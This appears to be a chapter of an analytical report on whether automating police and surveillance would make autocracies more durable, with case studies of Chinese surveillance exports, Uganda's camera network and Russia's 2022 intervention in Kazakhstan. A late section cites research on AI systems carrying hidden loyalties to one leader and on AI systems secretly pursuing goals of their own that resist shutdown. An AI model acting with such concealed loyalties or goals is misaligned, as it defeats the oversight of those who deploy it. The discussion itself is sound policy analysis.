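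### The police technology fair in Lianyungang

China's Ministry of Public Security promotes Chinese police equipment to foreign forces at a fair in the eastern port of Lianyungang. Zhao reported in the state newspaper Global Times that the fair opening on 8 September 2026 had more than 100 exhibitors and a section on services for exporting equipment. Visitors included police from Seychelles and delegates from Zimbabwe, Uzbekistan and Burkina Faso.

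One exhibitor offered drones that take off, patrol and land on their own while sending video to a command centre, and suggested using them to monitor crowds. Another system transcribes interrogations, picks out keywords and lets officers question suspects remotely. A robot dog can detect toxic gas. All of these machines assist officers, and Zhao described none that could restrain anyone.

The previous year's event included equipment a little closer to carrying out arrests. CGTN's *From drones to net launchers* (2025) listed long-range restraint devices and magnetic net launchers for trapping suspects. The Star's *AI-enhanced bodycams among advanced police gear China shows developing nations* (2025) reported that China also marketed devices with face recognition at the event.

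China also trained 2,700 foreign police officers in the year to September 2024 and promised to train 3,000 more over the next twelve months, according to *The Lianyungang Conference and Beijing's Attempts to Reshape Global Security* (Kwok, 2024). If the 2,700 had come evenly from 100 countries, each country would have sent 27, which might be enough to run a command centre but is far too few to maintain a national camera network.

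### Who buys surveillance AI?

Fairs show what companies hope to sell, but the best evidence of actual sales comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), which compiles 1,636 international deals made between 2008 and 2021. The four economists started with the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's 2019 surveillance index and found that only 313 described an actual AI trade deal. They then searched for more deals by the companies in those sources and by 2,878 surveillance AI companies in a financial database. Software extracted the details, and a person checked each entry.

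Among the world's 100 largest economies, China made 238 sales to 83 countries and the United States made 211 sales to 57 countries. The median contract was worth about $22 million for both Chinese and other sellers, but prices could be found for only about 5 percent of deals.

Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 8.5 deals each, compared with 18.2 for mature democracies. But they are also poorer on average and buy less of other advanced technologies. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared sales of surveillance AI with sales of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, adjusting for each buyer's GDP and distance from the seller.

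China was 60 percentage points less likely to sell a given mature democracy surveillance AI than another advanced technology. For autocracies and weak democracies, the gap was 38 points. The 22-point difference measures the lean of China's surveillance exports towards less democratic buyers, and the equivalent American figure was close to zero. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern. Neither did American companies' refusals to sell, since only three of the 23 companies in the data had announced a policy of refusing.

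The economists also found that when unrest in a less democratic country rose by one standard deviation, the chance that its government bought surveillance technology from China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no such rise in mature democracies or in American sales.

These estimates of timing are imprecise, and the lowest is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. Large contracts also often take more than a year to negotiate, so unrest may mainly speed up deals that officials were already discussing. Sales records also don't show whether the equipment worked or how the police used it.

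### Uganda's Huawei cameras

President Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled Uganda since 1986, ordered street cameras after gunmen killed a police spokesman in the capital, Kampala, in 2017. The government bought a $126 million system from Huawei, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rights Concerns Over License Plate Tracking* (2023). Daily Monitor's *Mega CCTV project called into question* reports that parliament approved a $104 million loan for it from Standard Chartered, a British bank. The police put 3,233 cameras in and around Kampala and 2,446 in other towns and along highways. The system cost about $22,000 per camera, including cables and command centres.

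Accounts differ on how many of the cameras work. In March 2022 a press report said that 1,776 of the 5,153 cameras had failed, about a third. The police replied that road and building works had affected only 450 of 5,709, according to Matooke Republic (2022). Three years later a minister told parliament that the cameras performed at 85 to 95 percent on average, UG Bulletin reported.

Cameras counted as working can still be useless when the police need them. Museveni complained that the cameras were ineffective at night, according to The Standard's *Museveni Demands Answers Over Non-Functional CCTV Cameras, Digital Number Plate Delays* (2024). An anonymous source told Daily Monitor that cameras in Kampala lacked the memory cards included in their original design, so they could lose footage during power cuts.

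According to the minister's figures, police had used footage to investigate 6,688 cases since 2018. Of these, 729 had ended in convictions and 168 in acquittals, 1,406 were in court, and the rest were with investigators. Ugandan police record more than 200,000 crimes a year, so footage played a part in well under 1 percent of them. At the purchase price, each conviction cost about $173,000. This does not account for any crimes the cameras deterred, which nobody has measured.

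The serious cases included a June 2021 attack on a minister, Katumba Wamala. Four gunmen on motorcycles fired 56 bullets at his car, wounding him and killing his daughter. He told parliament in October 2026 that camera footage had helped identify the men now on trial, according to *Ministers Katumba, Otafiire applaud Police CCTVs in crime fight* (Kimathi, 2026). The gunmen had hidden their number plates, so a system that relied on plates alone would not have identified them.

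### Opponents on camera

Opposition politicians expected the police to use the cameras against them. One, Ingrid Turinawe, called the project a tool "to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to BusinessLIVE's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan officials get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become Museveni's main rival. Huawei denied it. That case involved spyware rather than street cameras, but it suggests that a supplier's staff may do political work that the buyer's own police cannot.

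In November 2020 the police arrested Wine and another presidential candidate, and protests broke out. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the police confirmed that Huawei's cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 people they arrested, but did not say how many. Police and soldiers suppressed the protests themselves, and at least 54 people died.

Uganda still depends on large numbers of officers. In June 2026, security agencies arrested more than 2,300 people around Kampala in two weeks, according to allAfrica's *More Than 2,300 Arrested As Kampala Crime Fears Trigger Major Security Crackdown* (2026). The auditor general found that the police were short of more than 23,000 officers, according to Sanyu FM's *Auditor General Raises Concern Over Police Manpower Deficit*. The price of the Huawei system would have covered that many constables' pay for about three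 and a half years, excluding training and housing.

### The Russian number plates

In 2021 Uganda made its second big purchase, a $257 million deal with a Russian company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, for digital number plates that would let the authorities track vehicles. A transport official told parliament that duplicate plates had been common. Duplicates are a serious problem for automated fines because the penalty would go to the wrong owner.

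Five years later, ministers disagreed about whether the system worked, according to The Independent Uganda's *Katumba, Otafiire disagree over functionality of ITMS tracking system* (2026). Kahinda Otafiire, a former internal affairs minister, told parliament that it had been "useless" during his time in office. Neither man is neutral, because Otafiire had opposed the deal from the start and Katumba was transport minister when the government signed it. Katumba acknowledged that he was unsure whether the Russian system and the police cameras were connected.

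Uganda also tried to automate traffic fines. In June 2025 it began fining drivers based on camera evidence, but it suspended the scheme within weeks because drivers were furious about the size of the fines. The software was able to issue the fines, so politics limited enforcement before technology did, as with Iran's warning texts.

### The cost of upkeep

Parliament learned that fixing the Huawei network would cost at least 187 billion shillings (about $50 million), according to Daily Monitor. That was about two-fifths of the system's original cost. Dust and rain degraded the cameras, and roadworks cut the cables. One police region had more than 600 kilometres of optical fibre and only one network technician. The police also pay by rank instead of technical skill, so a constable with a degree earns no more than one who left school early. Some officers reportedly hide their qualifications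 to avoid technical work.

The government has been slow to pay for maintenance. Museveni wrote in May 2026 that a Ugandan company, Dealan Associates, had taken over after Western sanctions hit Huawei in 2019, and that the government at one point had no budget to pay Dealan. The internal affairs minister found 31.37 billion shillings, but officials allegedly held up the payments to demand kickbacks. Museveni put three of them on forced leave, according to Entebbe News' *Top officials in police, Internal Affairs under probe in CCTV payment scandal* (2026). The handover must have been gradual, since the police said in March 2022 that Huawei was still helping with repairs.

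Meanwhile, the police wanted to expand the network. Kampala Post's *Police Seeks $62M to Expand National CCTV Network* (2025) reported that a third phase was still unfunded. A president can hold an opening for new cameras bought with a loan, but repairs have to compete with wages for money every year. Other poor countries are therefore likely to have the same problems, although corruption made Uganda's worse.

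### What hold does the supplier keep?

A buyer depends on its supplier for spare parts, software updates and sometimes daily operation. Human Rights Watch reports that the Russian company and the Ugandan government will run the plate-tracking system together for its first ten years. The company also controls the supply of plates, and in September 2026 it blamed disrupted shipping for delays, according to The Independent Uganda's *Russian firm says it can install 1,500 digital plates daily* (2026).

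Software can give an outsider more direct control. In 2025 two security researchers found that Unitree's Go1 robot dog contained an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the right key could look through the robot's cameras or steer it. A police force that bought such robots could not be sure who else could control them.

Western suppliers sometimes withdraw for political reasons. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools unlock phones, stopped some Serbian customers from using its products in 2025 after Amnesty International showed that the authorities had used them against activists and journalists. China has shown little interest in imposing such limits. The Insider suggests that as Huawei makes more of its own AI chips, China could sell other autocracies complete systems that need no Western licence. Buying these systems would free those governments from American pressure but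 make them more dependent on China.

How quickly a supplier could disrupt enforcement depends on the equipment. As in the Gulf, a lack of spare parts would probably take too long to matter during an uprising, but a service that runs on the supplier's cloud could stop within minutes. A ruler who distrusts his own soldiers would be unwise to rely on such a service during a crisis, unless he trusts the foreign government more than he trusts them.

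### Pei's argument against export

In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), Pei said that foreign autocracies buying Chinese equipment would get better at surveillance but could not reproduce China's surveillance state, because they "cannot import the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. The party reaches into workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods, and its power over people's lives helps it recruit informants, most of them unpaid. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one person.

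Pei estimates that informants make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of China's population. Uganda would need between 320,000 and 510,000 informants to match that share, several times the size of its police force. Museveni's party has local branches, but it does not control jobs and housing as the Chinese Communist Party does.

Some buyers are better organised. Laos, which Beraja and colleagues list as the buyer of a Huawei safe city system in 2015, has a similarly organised ruling communist party. Ethiopia's former ruling coalition made one person in each small group responsible for five others, which helped local officials watch villages closely. Pei's argument is therefore weaker for such countries, but even a dense organisation does not guarantee control. Mass protests led Ethiopia's prime minister to resign in 2018 despite this network.

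Automation might make the Chinese model easier to copy by reducing the number of people it needs. Phone location data can replace some of the five people watching a dissident. Language models could take over some of the informants' listening, as they could in China, and by late 2026 a government can download a capable model and run it on its own computers. But the police still have to obtain messages for the model to read, which is difficult when people use encrypted apps. A model also can't threaten someone's job or persuade a neighbour to cooperate.

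Automation would also replace a shortage of cooperative citizens with a shortage of skilled technicians. An imported automated system needs hundreds of technicians whom the government pays on time, far fewer than the millions of citizens China's system relies on, but Uganda has struggled to find even those. Better machines may eventually diagnose their own faults, but people will still have to repair physical damage such as cut cables.

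The supplier could send technicians with the machines, as Huawei and the Russian company did. This is the most serious challenge to Pei's argument, because a ruler could get the skills his state lacks without building a party like China's. He would have fewer of his own people to fear, but his control would depend on foreigners, as it did for the Gulf rulers who hired foreign soldiers. Foreign technicians could keep cameras and databases running, but they could not supply the local knowledge that informants provide.

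### Which tasks can a government buy?

A government can buy the technology for routine enforcement, such as cameras that read number plates and software that sends fines, but it has to supply accurate vehicle registers, reliable electricity and a way to collect the money. It also has to withstand drivers' anger, and Uganda's government chose to give in to it.

A poor government can buy tools for finding the people it wants to arrest and some new tools for stopping them. It could mount a net launcher on a drone or a robot, for example, and fire it by remote control. An officer would still have to untangle the suspect, search him and take him to a cell, because no seller offers a machine that does all of that.

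Governments can also buy drones that drop gas, fire pepper balls or kill people, and could use them to help suppress a crowd. No machine yet on sale can hold a square after the crowd has scattered. In a poor country, the cheapest way to hold it is still to send police and soldiers, provided they obey.

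## Would automation make an autocracy last longer?

A ruler whose police and soldiers obey every order can still lose power to his own generals, in an election or after an economic collapse. Authoritarian resilience therefore depends on more than obedient enforcers, since it is the ability of an undemocratic government to survive protest, coups, splits in the elite and economic failure. Replacing police and soldiers with machines would probably protect a ruler better against mass protest, but it might also make coups easier.

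### How autocracies end

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, counted how autocratic regimes ended, using a data set that two of them had built with the political scientist Barbara Geddes. Of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, about a third fell to coups and 16 percent to protests. Only about 40 fell from 2001 to 2017, about 9 percent of them to coups (roughly four regimes), 23 percent to protests (roughly nine) and about as many to elections. QoG's *Regime Failure* lists the other categories, which include civil war, foreign invasion and insiders changing the rules.

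A regime in these data is a ruling group and its rules for choosing leaders, so it can outlast a dictator, and about half the time it does. Up to 2010, about 13 percent of military regimes broke down each year, compared with about 2 percent of monarchies. Force, meaning a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion, ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, and more than 60 percent of dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often negotiated their exit from power. Personalist rulers have the most to fear from losing power, since about 69 percent of them faced exile, prison or death afterwards.

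Machines would help autocrats most against uprisings, because a crowd could no longer win by persuading soldiers to stand aside. They would also help some rulers stay in power after losing an election, since many of the elections that ended autocracies came during mass protests, and a defeated ruler can stay only if someone will defend him. In the Gambia, Yahya Jammeh lost the 2016 election and refused to leave, but his army chief would not fight the West African troops sent to remove him. Police robots would not have stopped those troops, though they could have controlled a crowd of voters.

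Automating the lower ranks does little to prevent coups, since the plotters are usually officers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, attribute the recent decline in coups partly to changes in Western policy after the Cold War, so the decline does not show that rulers have solved this problem. They also note that military regimes fell from 38 percent of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 to under 10 percent when they wrote. A new way of staging coups could reverse the decline in coups.

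### Do censorship and cameras keep rulers in power?

Frantz and colleagues also scored dictatorships on digital repression, using experts' ratings of six practices, including monitoring social media, filtering the internet and shutting it down. They compared each dictatorship with itself over time, adjusting for population, the leader's years in office and the government's technical capacity. A rise of one unit on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. In an average year that chance was 58 percent.

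The evidence on survival is weaker. When Frantz and colleagues compared different dictatorships, those scoring one unit higher on digital repression had an annual risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.7 percent. If that difference lasted 20 years, a dictatorship's chance of surviving the whole period would rise from about 47 to 62 percent. But the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. And when a dictatorship increased its digital repression, its own risk of collapse hardly changed. The difference between dictatorships may exist because stable governments are better at censorship.

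The index does not measure street cameras or face recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about them, and it is no evidence about robots. It does suggest that surveillance has not left enforcers without work. When digital repression increased, torture and political killings increased too, probably because governments had better information about whom to target. In Egypt, the authorities used spyware on dissidents' phones and arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

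*AI-tocracy* (2023), by the four economists who compiled the data on surveillance exports, matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest. Local police bought more face recognition after unrest, so the places with the most cameras also had the most unrest, which makes it hard to tell what the purchases achieved. The paper therefore examined how unrest responded to the weather. More people protest on fine days, but in areas that had already bought a lot of face recognition, fine weather no longer brought the same increase in unrest. Companies that won government contracts also produced about 49 percent more software over the next two years, so repression helped pay for better technology.

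This is good evidence that cameras discourage local protest. But most local protests in China concern wages, land or officials' misconduct, and few threaten the government. The study also drew its incidents from news reports, and places that suppress protest well may suppress reporting too. Human police backed up all of these cameras, so the study measures how much cameras help officers. It cannot show whether people would fear a camera as much if only a machine could respond to what it recorded.

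### When enforcers refuse

The most relevant evidence on force comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that 53 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed when members of the security forces defected.

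That figure makes most sense as a ratio of odds. If a campaign had a one in ten chance of success without defections, multiplying its odds by 46 would raise that chance to about 84 percent. Removing defections would not necessarily reduce success by that much. Soldiers often change sides because they can see that the government is losing, so some defections are a result of the campaign's success. Movements can also win through strikes or splits in the elite.

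Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010. Governments therefore became better at surviving them before any government had replaced its riot troops with machines. Smaller campaigns and a heavier reliance on street marches probably explain some of the decline.

East Germany shows how little surveillance can do by itself. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had almost 100,000 employees and at least 500,000 informants in a country of about 16 million, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Digital Dictators* (2020). Yet on 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig past thousands of armed police and soldiers who did not shoot. Moscow was no longer willing to rescue the government, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

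Robots would have obeyed an order to fire, but East Germany's leaders never gave a clear one. Although automation removes the problem of reluctant soldiers, it doesn't remove leaders' doubts about whether a massacre would save them. But some leaders hold back mainly because they expect their troops to refuse, and automation would make those leaders more dangerous.

### False alarms and missed threats

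*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that a government using AI to stop a movement before it reached the streets would always make one of two serious mistakes, because any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags many harmless people, which overloads the police and creates new grievances. Raising it reduces these problems but lets more opponents through.

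In the imagined city of ten million, a system that was 99 percent accurate flagged nearly 100,000 innocent people along with 990 protest organisers. The government could raise the threshold to cut the list to 1,000 people, but then it might miss half the organisers.

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two mistakes. Their main example is China, which enforced strict Covid controls for nearly three years and then dropped most of them on 7 December 2022, soon after the protests, while police continued to detain participants. The example is imperfect because the health codes were not designed to predict rebellion, and much of the anger was about the lockdowns, which would have been unpopular even if the software had been perfect.

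They also believe that better AI cannot remove the problem. They are right in principle, but better AI could make the problem much smaller. If a second, independent check wrongly flagged 1 percent of the people it examined, the nearly 100,000 false alarms would fall to about 1,000. Real checks are not independent, since two systems will often wrongly flag the same journalist. Still, a language model could clear many of the wrongly flagged people by reading their messages. A government can also make mistakes less serious by starting with a warning call instead of an arrest.

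Better software would do less to solve two other problems they raise. Once people know what the system detects, they change their behaviour, for example by using code words or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also have reasons to distort the data. They may hide incidents if told to keep the peace, or invent threats if told to be vigilant. Companies also exaggerate how reliable their products are.

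These errors affect prediction, but a ruler can find a crowd that has already gathered without it. If surveillance keeps missing the start of uprisings, machines that can suppress crowds become more valuable to a ruler.

### Honest information and blame

Fear makes it harder for a ruler to know what people think, because people pretend to support a government they privately oppose. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that advertising AI as all-seeing makes the problem worse. It frightens people into obeying even where the police can't monitor them, and the ruler may mistake their obedience for support.

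Human enforcers have relatives and neighbours, so they are one of the ways bad news reaches a ruler. When Bangladeshi officers told their army chief that they did not want to shoot, they were also warning him how unpopular the government had become. If Sheikh Hasina had heard that warning a month earlier and acted on it, she might have stayed in power. A ruler with a force of machines would get no such warning from it, although one who trusted it completely might not care.

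Technology can also give rulers more information. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that Chinese censors often leave complaints about local corruption online so that the central government can watch its own officials. Whether automation leaves a ruler better or worse informed probably depends on whether people still feel safe enough to complain.

Automation may also make it harder for a government to shift blame. When an officer kills a protester, the government can call him a rogue and put him on trial. Similarly, the city of Zhengzhou punished five officials over the misuse of health codes. If a national system made the decision, someone in the capital must have approved its rules. Since March 2022, China has required large online platforms to file details of certain recommendation algorithms with its internet regulator. This gives Beijing more control over the settings but makes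 a claim of ignorance less plausible. Officials could still blame a fault, a hacker or the manufacturer, and some people would believe them.

### Economic failure and succession

A robot can clear strikers from a factory gate but cannot make them work. In late 1978, striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production while the shah's army was still largely intact. If strikes cause a government to run out of money, it also struggles to pay its remaining enforcers, engineers and suppliers.

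Strikes have this power because the economy needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst governments of the past relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs, and they fear that AI could remove this limit too. An autocracy that had automated both its economy and its police would be much harder to bring down than one that had automated only its police. No state is close to automating both yet, but doing so would weaken this counter-argument considerably.

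Succession is a separate problem, because someone has to inherit control of the machines. If they respond only to the ruler's personal codes, his sudden death leaves control with whoever has copied the codes, or with nobody. If they respond to whoever holds his office, a plotter who seizes the office also gains the whole force. Naming an heir in advance and giving him access reduces the first risk, but the heir could then take power early, as Qatar's crown prince did in 1995.

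Machines would also concentrate power in the ruler's hands, which may affect regimes differently. *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) found that military-led regimes don't last as long as civilian ones, and that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes more durable but party-led ones less so. If machines have the same effect, they might prolong the rule of a junta and shorten that of a party like China's. A strong party can survive its leader's death partly because he does not control everything.

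### From many enforcers to a few engineers

Replacing enforcers with machines shifts an autocrat's need for loyalty to the people who build, update, command and repair those machines, who may include a foreign supplier's staff. Even surveillance without robots creates some of this dependence, as Weber noted of China's central camera feeds. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* predicts that digital control will become an autocracy's weak point.

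*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how needing fewer people could make it easier to seize power. It describes three dangers: someone could build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that others trust, or a small group could get sole access to AI much stronger than anyone else's. The paper focuses mainly on democracies, but a dictator with an automated army would face the second and third dangers himself.

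Disobedient soldiers have sometimes saved the government in power. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials, including the head of the KGB, detained the president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into Moscow. Elite troops balked at storming the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If the assault force had consisted of machines under KGB command, the plotters would not have needed to persuade any troops. A ruler who replaces soldiers because they might refuse to fire on the public also loses the chance that they would refuse to join a coup against him.

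A few dozen engineers and commanders are much easier to pay, vet and watch than 27,000 soldiers. The ruler can read their messages and make sure they would lose everything if he fell. Ordinary conspiracies are also harder to hide in such a small group. But an engineer could hide an instruction in the software without conspiring with anyone, so there may be no messages to read. The ruler would then face the guardianship dilemma with people whose work he cannot understand well enough to check.

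### Safeguards a ruler might seek

The most obvious safeguards resemble coup-proofing, with machines and engineers in place of regiments.

| Who could betray the ruler | How | Possible safeguard | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Hide an instruction that hands over control | Have a rival team inspect the software | The inspectors could hide one too, or miss it |
| Staff who send updates | Disable every machine at once | Require several approvals, or stop updates in a crisis | Old software is easier to hack |
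| Commanders and operators | Attack the ruler, or do nothing | Divide the machines between rival commands | Rival forces may fail to work together |
| Repair crews | Leave machines uncharged | Keep spare machines at several depots | Every depot needs loyal staff |
| Foreign supplier | Withdraw service or use remote access | Buy from several countries and run the software locally | This needs skilled staff of the ruler's own |

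Splitting the command codes shows the central difficulty, which is that guarding against a coup can make it easier to block the ruler's orders. In an invented example, five commanders each hold part of the code, and each has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal. If any one of them can command the machines alone, the chance that at least one could use them for a coup is 41 percent. Requiring all five to agree makes a coup almost impossible, but leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one would block the ruler's own order. Requiring three of the five puts both risks at about 0.9 percent.

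The three-out-of-five rule solves this problem only if the commanders decide independently. In a crisis they would watch one another, and whatever made one abandon the ruler would probably sway the others. The rule would then protect him from a lone traitor but do little against a shared loss of confidence, which is how many governments fall.

To prevent coups, Davidson and his co-authors recommend testing AI systems for secret loyalties, spreading access to strong AI among several groups, and building systems that refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. A dictator would welcome the tests. He would also like systems that refused his generals, but not if they might refuse him too. However, if a system is designed to obey illegal orders from him alone, plotters know exactly whom to impersonate.

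*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) discusses a similar concentration of power inside AI companies, where a few insiders may have access to systems that outsiders never see. It suggests tiers of access, closer monitoring and two bodies to oversee how companies use their strongest systems internally. A ruler could easily copy the first two, but an oversight body with real authority would be riskier for him because its members would know how the machines work and have the power to stop them.

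Stix and colleagues also warn about AI systems that secretly pursue goals of their own. A ruler with human troops in reserve could try to shut such a system down, but a ruler who had dismissed them all would have few options. This is a reason to expect most rulers to keep a human guard even if machines become very good. The guard would bring back some of the old loyalty problem, but the ruler could keep it small.

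### Would fewer uprisings outweigh more coups?

Recent regime collapses give a rough idea of how these effects might balance. Of every 100 autocratic regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, about 23 fell to protests and nine to coups. If automation prevented all of those uprisings and other causes stayed the same, coups would have to become about three and a half times as common to cancel out the gain. They would then account for roughly a third of the original 100, close to their share before 2001.

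The calculation probably understates what rulers would gain, because suppressing protest would also prevent some election defeats. But it assumes machines that can hold a street against a large crowd, which nobody has yet built.

An autocrat may be most vulnerable during the transition to automation. Officers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to stage a coup while they still command troops. In Ghana, the army overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 partly because he had built up a separate presidential guard and given it better equipment. To avoid a coup, a ruler would have to automate slowly and keep paying officers he no longer needed, which would use up much of the expected savings.

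## How would early adopters change the prospects of other autocracies?

If an autocracy becomes the first to automate its internal security, other governments might copy its methods, obtain its machines or ask it for help in a crisis, and their opponents might stop hoping that soldiers will change sides. No state has an automated force yet, so any claim about the effects of one abroad is conjecture. The evidence comes from what autocracies have shared in the past, such as laws, equipment and troops.

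### Copying laws and internet shutdowns

Copying between governments is easiest to prove with laws, because their wording can be compared. In 2012 Russia began requiring politically active organisations with foreign funding to register as "foreign agents". Kyrgyzstan's parliament rejected a similar bill in 2016, then passed one in 2024 that followed the Russian text closely. Georgia's government withdrew its version after protests in 2023 and pushed it through a year later. Both countries could easily copy the text, but when they adopted it depended on local politics.

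Internet shutdowns have spread too. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 196 in 25 countries in 2018 and 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Governments may have copied one another, but those facing similar protests could also have adopted shutdowns independently. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan both cut off the internet and declared states of emergency during mass protests in 2022, six months apart. Aisarina (2023), in *Authoritarian learning and diffusion*, attributes some of their measures partly to learning from other autocracies. But both countries inherited similar institutions from the Soviet Union, which could also explain the resemblance.

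Some governments help each other directly. Freedom House's *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* (2026) identified six governments that were pursuing opponents abroad for the first time, although some may have done so earlier undetected. One was Kenya, whose foreign minister admitted that Kenyan officers had helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in 2024.

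Machines would probably spread more slowly than laws because they cost money and need repair. Other rulers could still learn for free which machines had worked, if the first adopter told the truth. In July 2026, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee announced that AI had helped identify hundreds of suspects from video, according to The Insider. That claim might interest foreign police chiefs, but it doesn't include the number of innocent people the software picked out.

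### Supplying machines and designs

China already sells surveillance AI to many autocracies, according to trade data compiled by Beraja and colleagues. A supplier can also help a buyer manufacture the equipment itself. Iran sold attack drones to Russia in 2022 and then helped it build a factory to make them, under a deal reportedly worth $1.75 billion. Few autocracies have enough industry to run such a factory, so most would remain dependent on their supplier.

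A company in an early-adopting state might also use recordings of thousands of real arrests to train software for a foreign police force that had never run a trial. An ally with machines in storage could lend them at short notice, which would help rulers who, like Sheikh Hasina, recognised the need too late. Both possibilities are conjecture.

### The rescue in Kazakhstan, January 2022

On 1 January 2022 the price of liquefied petroleum gas, which many people in Kazakhstan use in their cars, doubled to 120 tenge (about €0.24) a litre. Protests began the next day in the oil-producing west and reached Almaty, the largest city, by 4 January. On 5 January rioters there burned public buildings, looted gun shops and attacked police stations, according to *Kazakhstan, January 2022* (Samaran 2022). Some occupied a building of the KNB, the national security service, whose elite counter-terrorism unit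 did not respond. Prosecutors later charged the KNB's head with treason.

That day President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev declared a state of emergency and took over the Security Council from his predecessor, Nursultan Nazarbayev. He also asked for help from the Collective Security Treaty Organization (CSTO), a Russian-led alliance of former Soviet states. He blamed "international terrorist gangs", according to Meduza's *CSTO troops to complete withdrawal from Kazakhstan by January 19* (2022), but nobody has produced convincing evidence of foreign involvement.

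Russian special forces landed at dawn on 6 January. The alliance put the whole force at about 2,000 troops, while *CSTO Deployed in Kazakhstan Crisis* (McDermott, 2022) gives 2,500, mostly Russians. The troops guarded up to 14 sites, including airfields, power plants and television centres, but did not fight. This freed Kazakh forces to confront the rioters, under orders from Tokayev to shoot to kill.

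Tokayev announced on 10 January that order had returned. The last foreign troops left on 19 January, according to The Astana Times' *CSTO Peacekeepers Complete Their Mission, Withdraw from Kazakhstan*. By the official count, 238 people died in the unrest. Human Rights Watch (2022) documented excessive force by the security forces. Tokayev emerged politically stronger and removed many of Nazarbayev's relatives and allies from office.

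Researchers disagree about why the alliance intervened in Kazakhstan. Libman and Davidzon (2023), in *How to intervene symbolically*, argue that the alliance sent troops because it knew Kazakhstan could cope alone, and that their purpose was to show Tokayev's rivals that Moscow backed him. Anisin (2026), in *From Almaty to Minsk*, compares the deployment with six crises in which the alliance stayed out. He concludes that it intervenes when a member's security forces become unreliable and a government unfriendly to Moscow might take over.

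With the KNB standing idle, Moscow could hardly have been certain on 5 January that Tokayev would survive. But keeping the soldiers out of street fighting limited what Russia would lose if he fell. Both explanations may be right, since a show of support is most useful when some of the ruler's own forces are wavering, but one rescue is not enough evidence to settle the question.

### How machines would change the price of a rescue

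A government that sends troops abroad risks their lives and its own popularity. Libman notes that street fighting in a foreign country would hardly have been popular in Russia. Machines would reduce both risks, and small ones are easy to transport. Russia's defence ministry said the Kazakhstan airlift used 70 Il-76 transport planes and five larger An-124s. If a small drone and its batteries weigh 10 kilograms, one Il-76 could carry 4,000 of them in a 40-tonne load.

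The troops in Kazakhstan also did the kind of work that is easiest to automate. Keeping people out of a power plant needs sensors and perhaps remotely operated guns. So machines might be able to carry out a rescue like this one well before they could suppress an uprising alone, but someone would have to install them before the crisis.

But help that requires little of the sender may be less convincing. Tokayev's rivals could see from the Russian paratroopers on the ground that Moscow had something to lose. A planeload of drones would give them much less evidence of how far Moscow would go to protect him.

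Syria shows another limit. Starting in 2015, Russian air power helped save Bashar al-Assad's government, but the government collapsed within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive in late 2024. Many of Assad's soldiers stopped fighting, and Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine. Aircraft could not hold cities without troops, and neither could today's drones.

China might also compete with Russia to rescue other autocrats. In January 2022 it offered Kazakhstan law-enforcement and security cooperation, according to The Nation's *Protests in Kazakhstan Rattle Russia and China*. If China had police robots to spare, it could give a ruler direct help without stationing many Chinese soldiers in his country. That is conjecture too, and a ruler might find foreign robots on his streets as embarrassing as foreign troops.

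### Would protesters stay at home?

People have less reason to protest if they think soldiers will never change sides. An example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how a small loss of hope could have a large effect. Suppose one person in a group of 100 will protest alone, a second will join if one other person is protesting, a third if two are, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If each of them then needs one more companion than before, nobody protests.

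The evidence from real crowds is mixed. According to *The Digital Dictators*, people who assume the government is monitoring them change their behaviour even without physical repression. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) predicts that autonomous weapons will frighten people away from peaceful protest. Fear kept many Iranians at home after January 2026, but they had seen the killings in their own cities.

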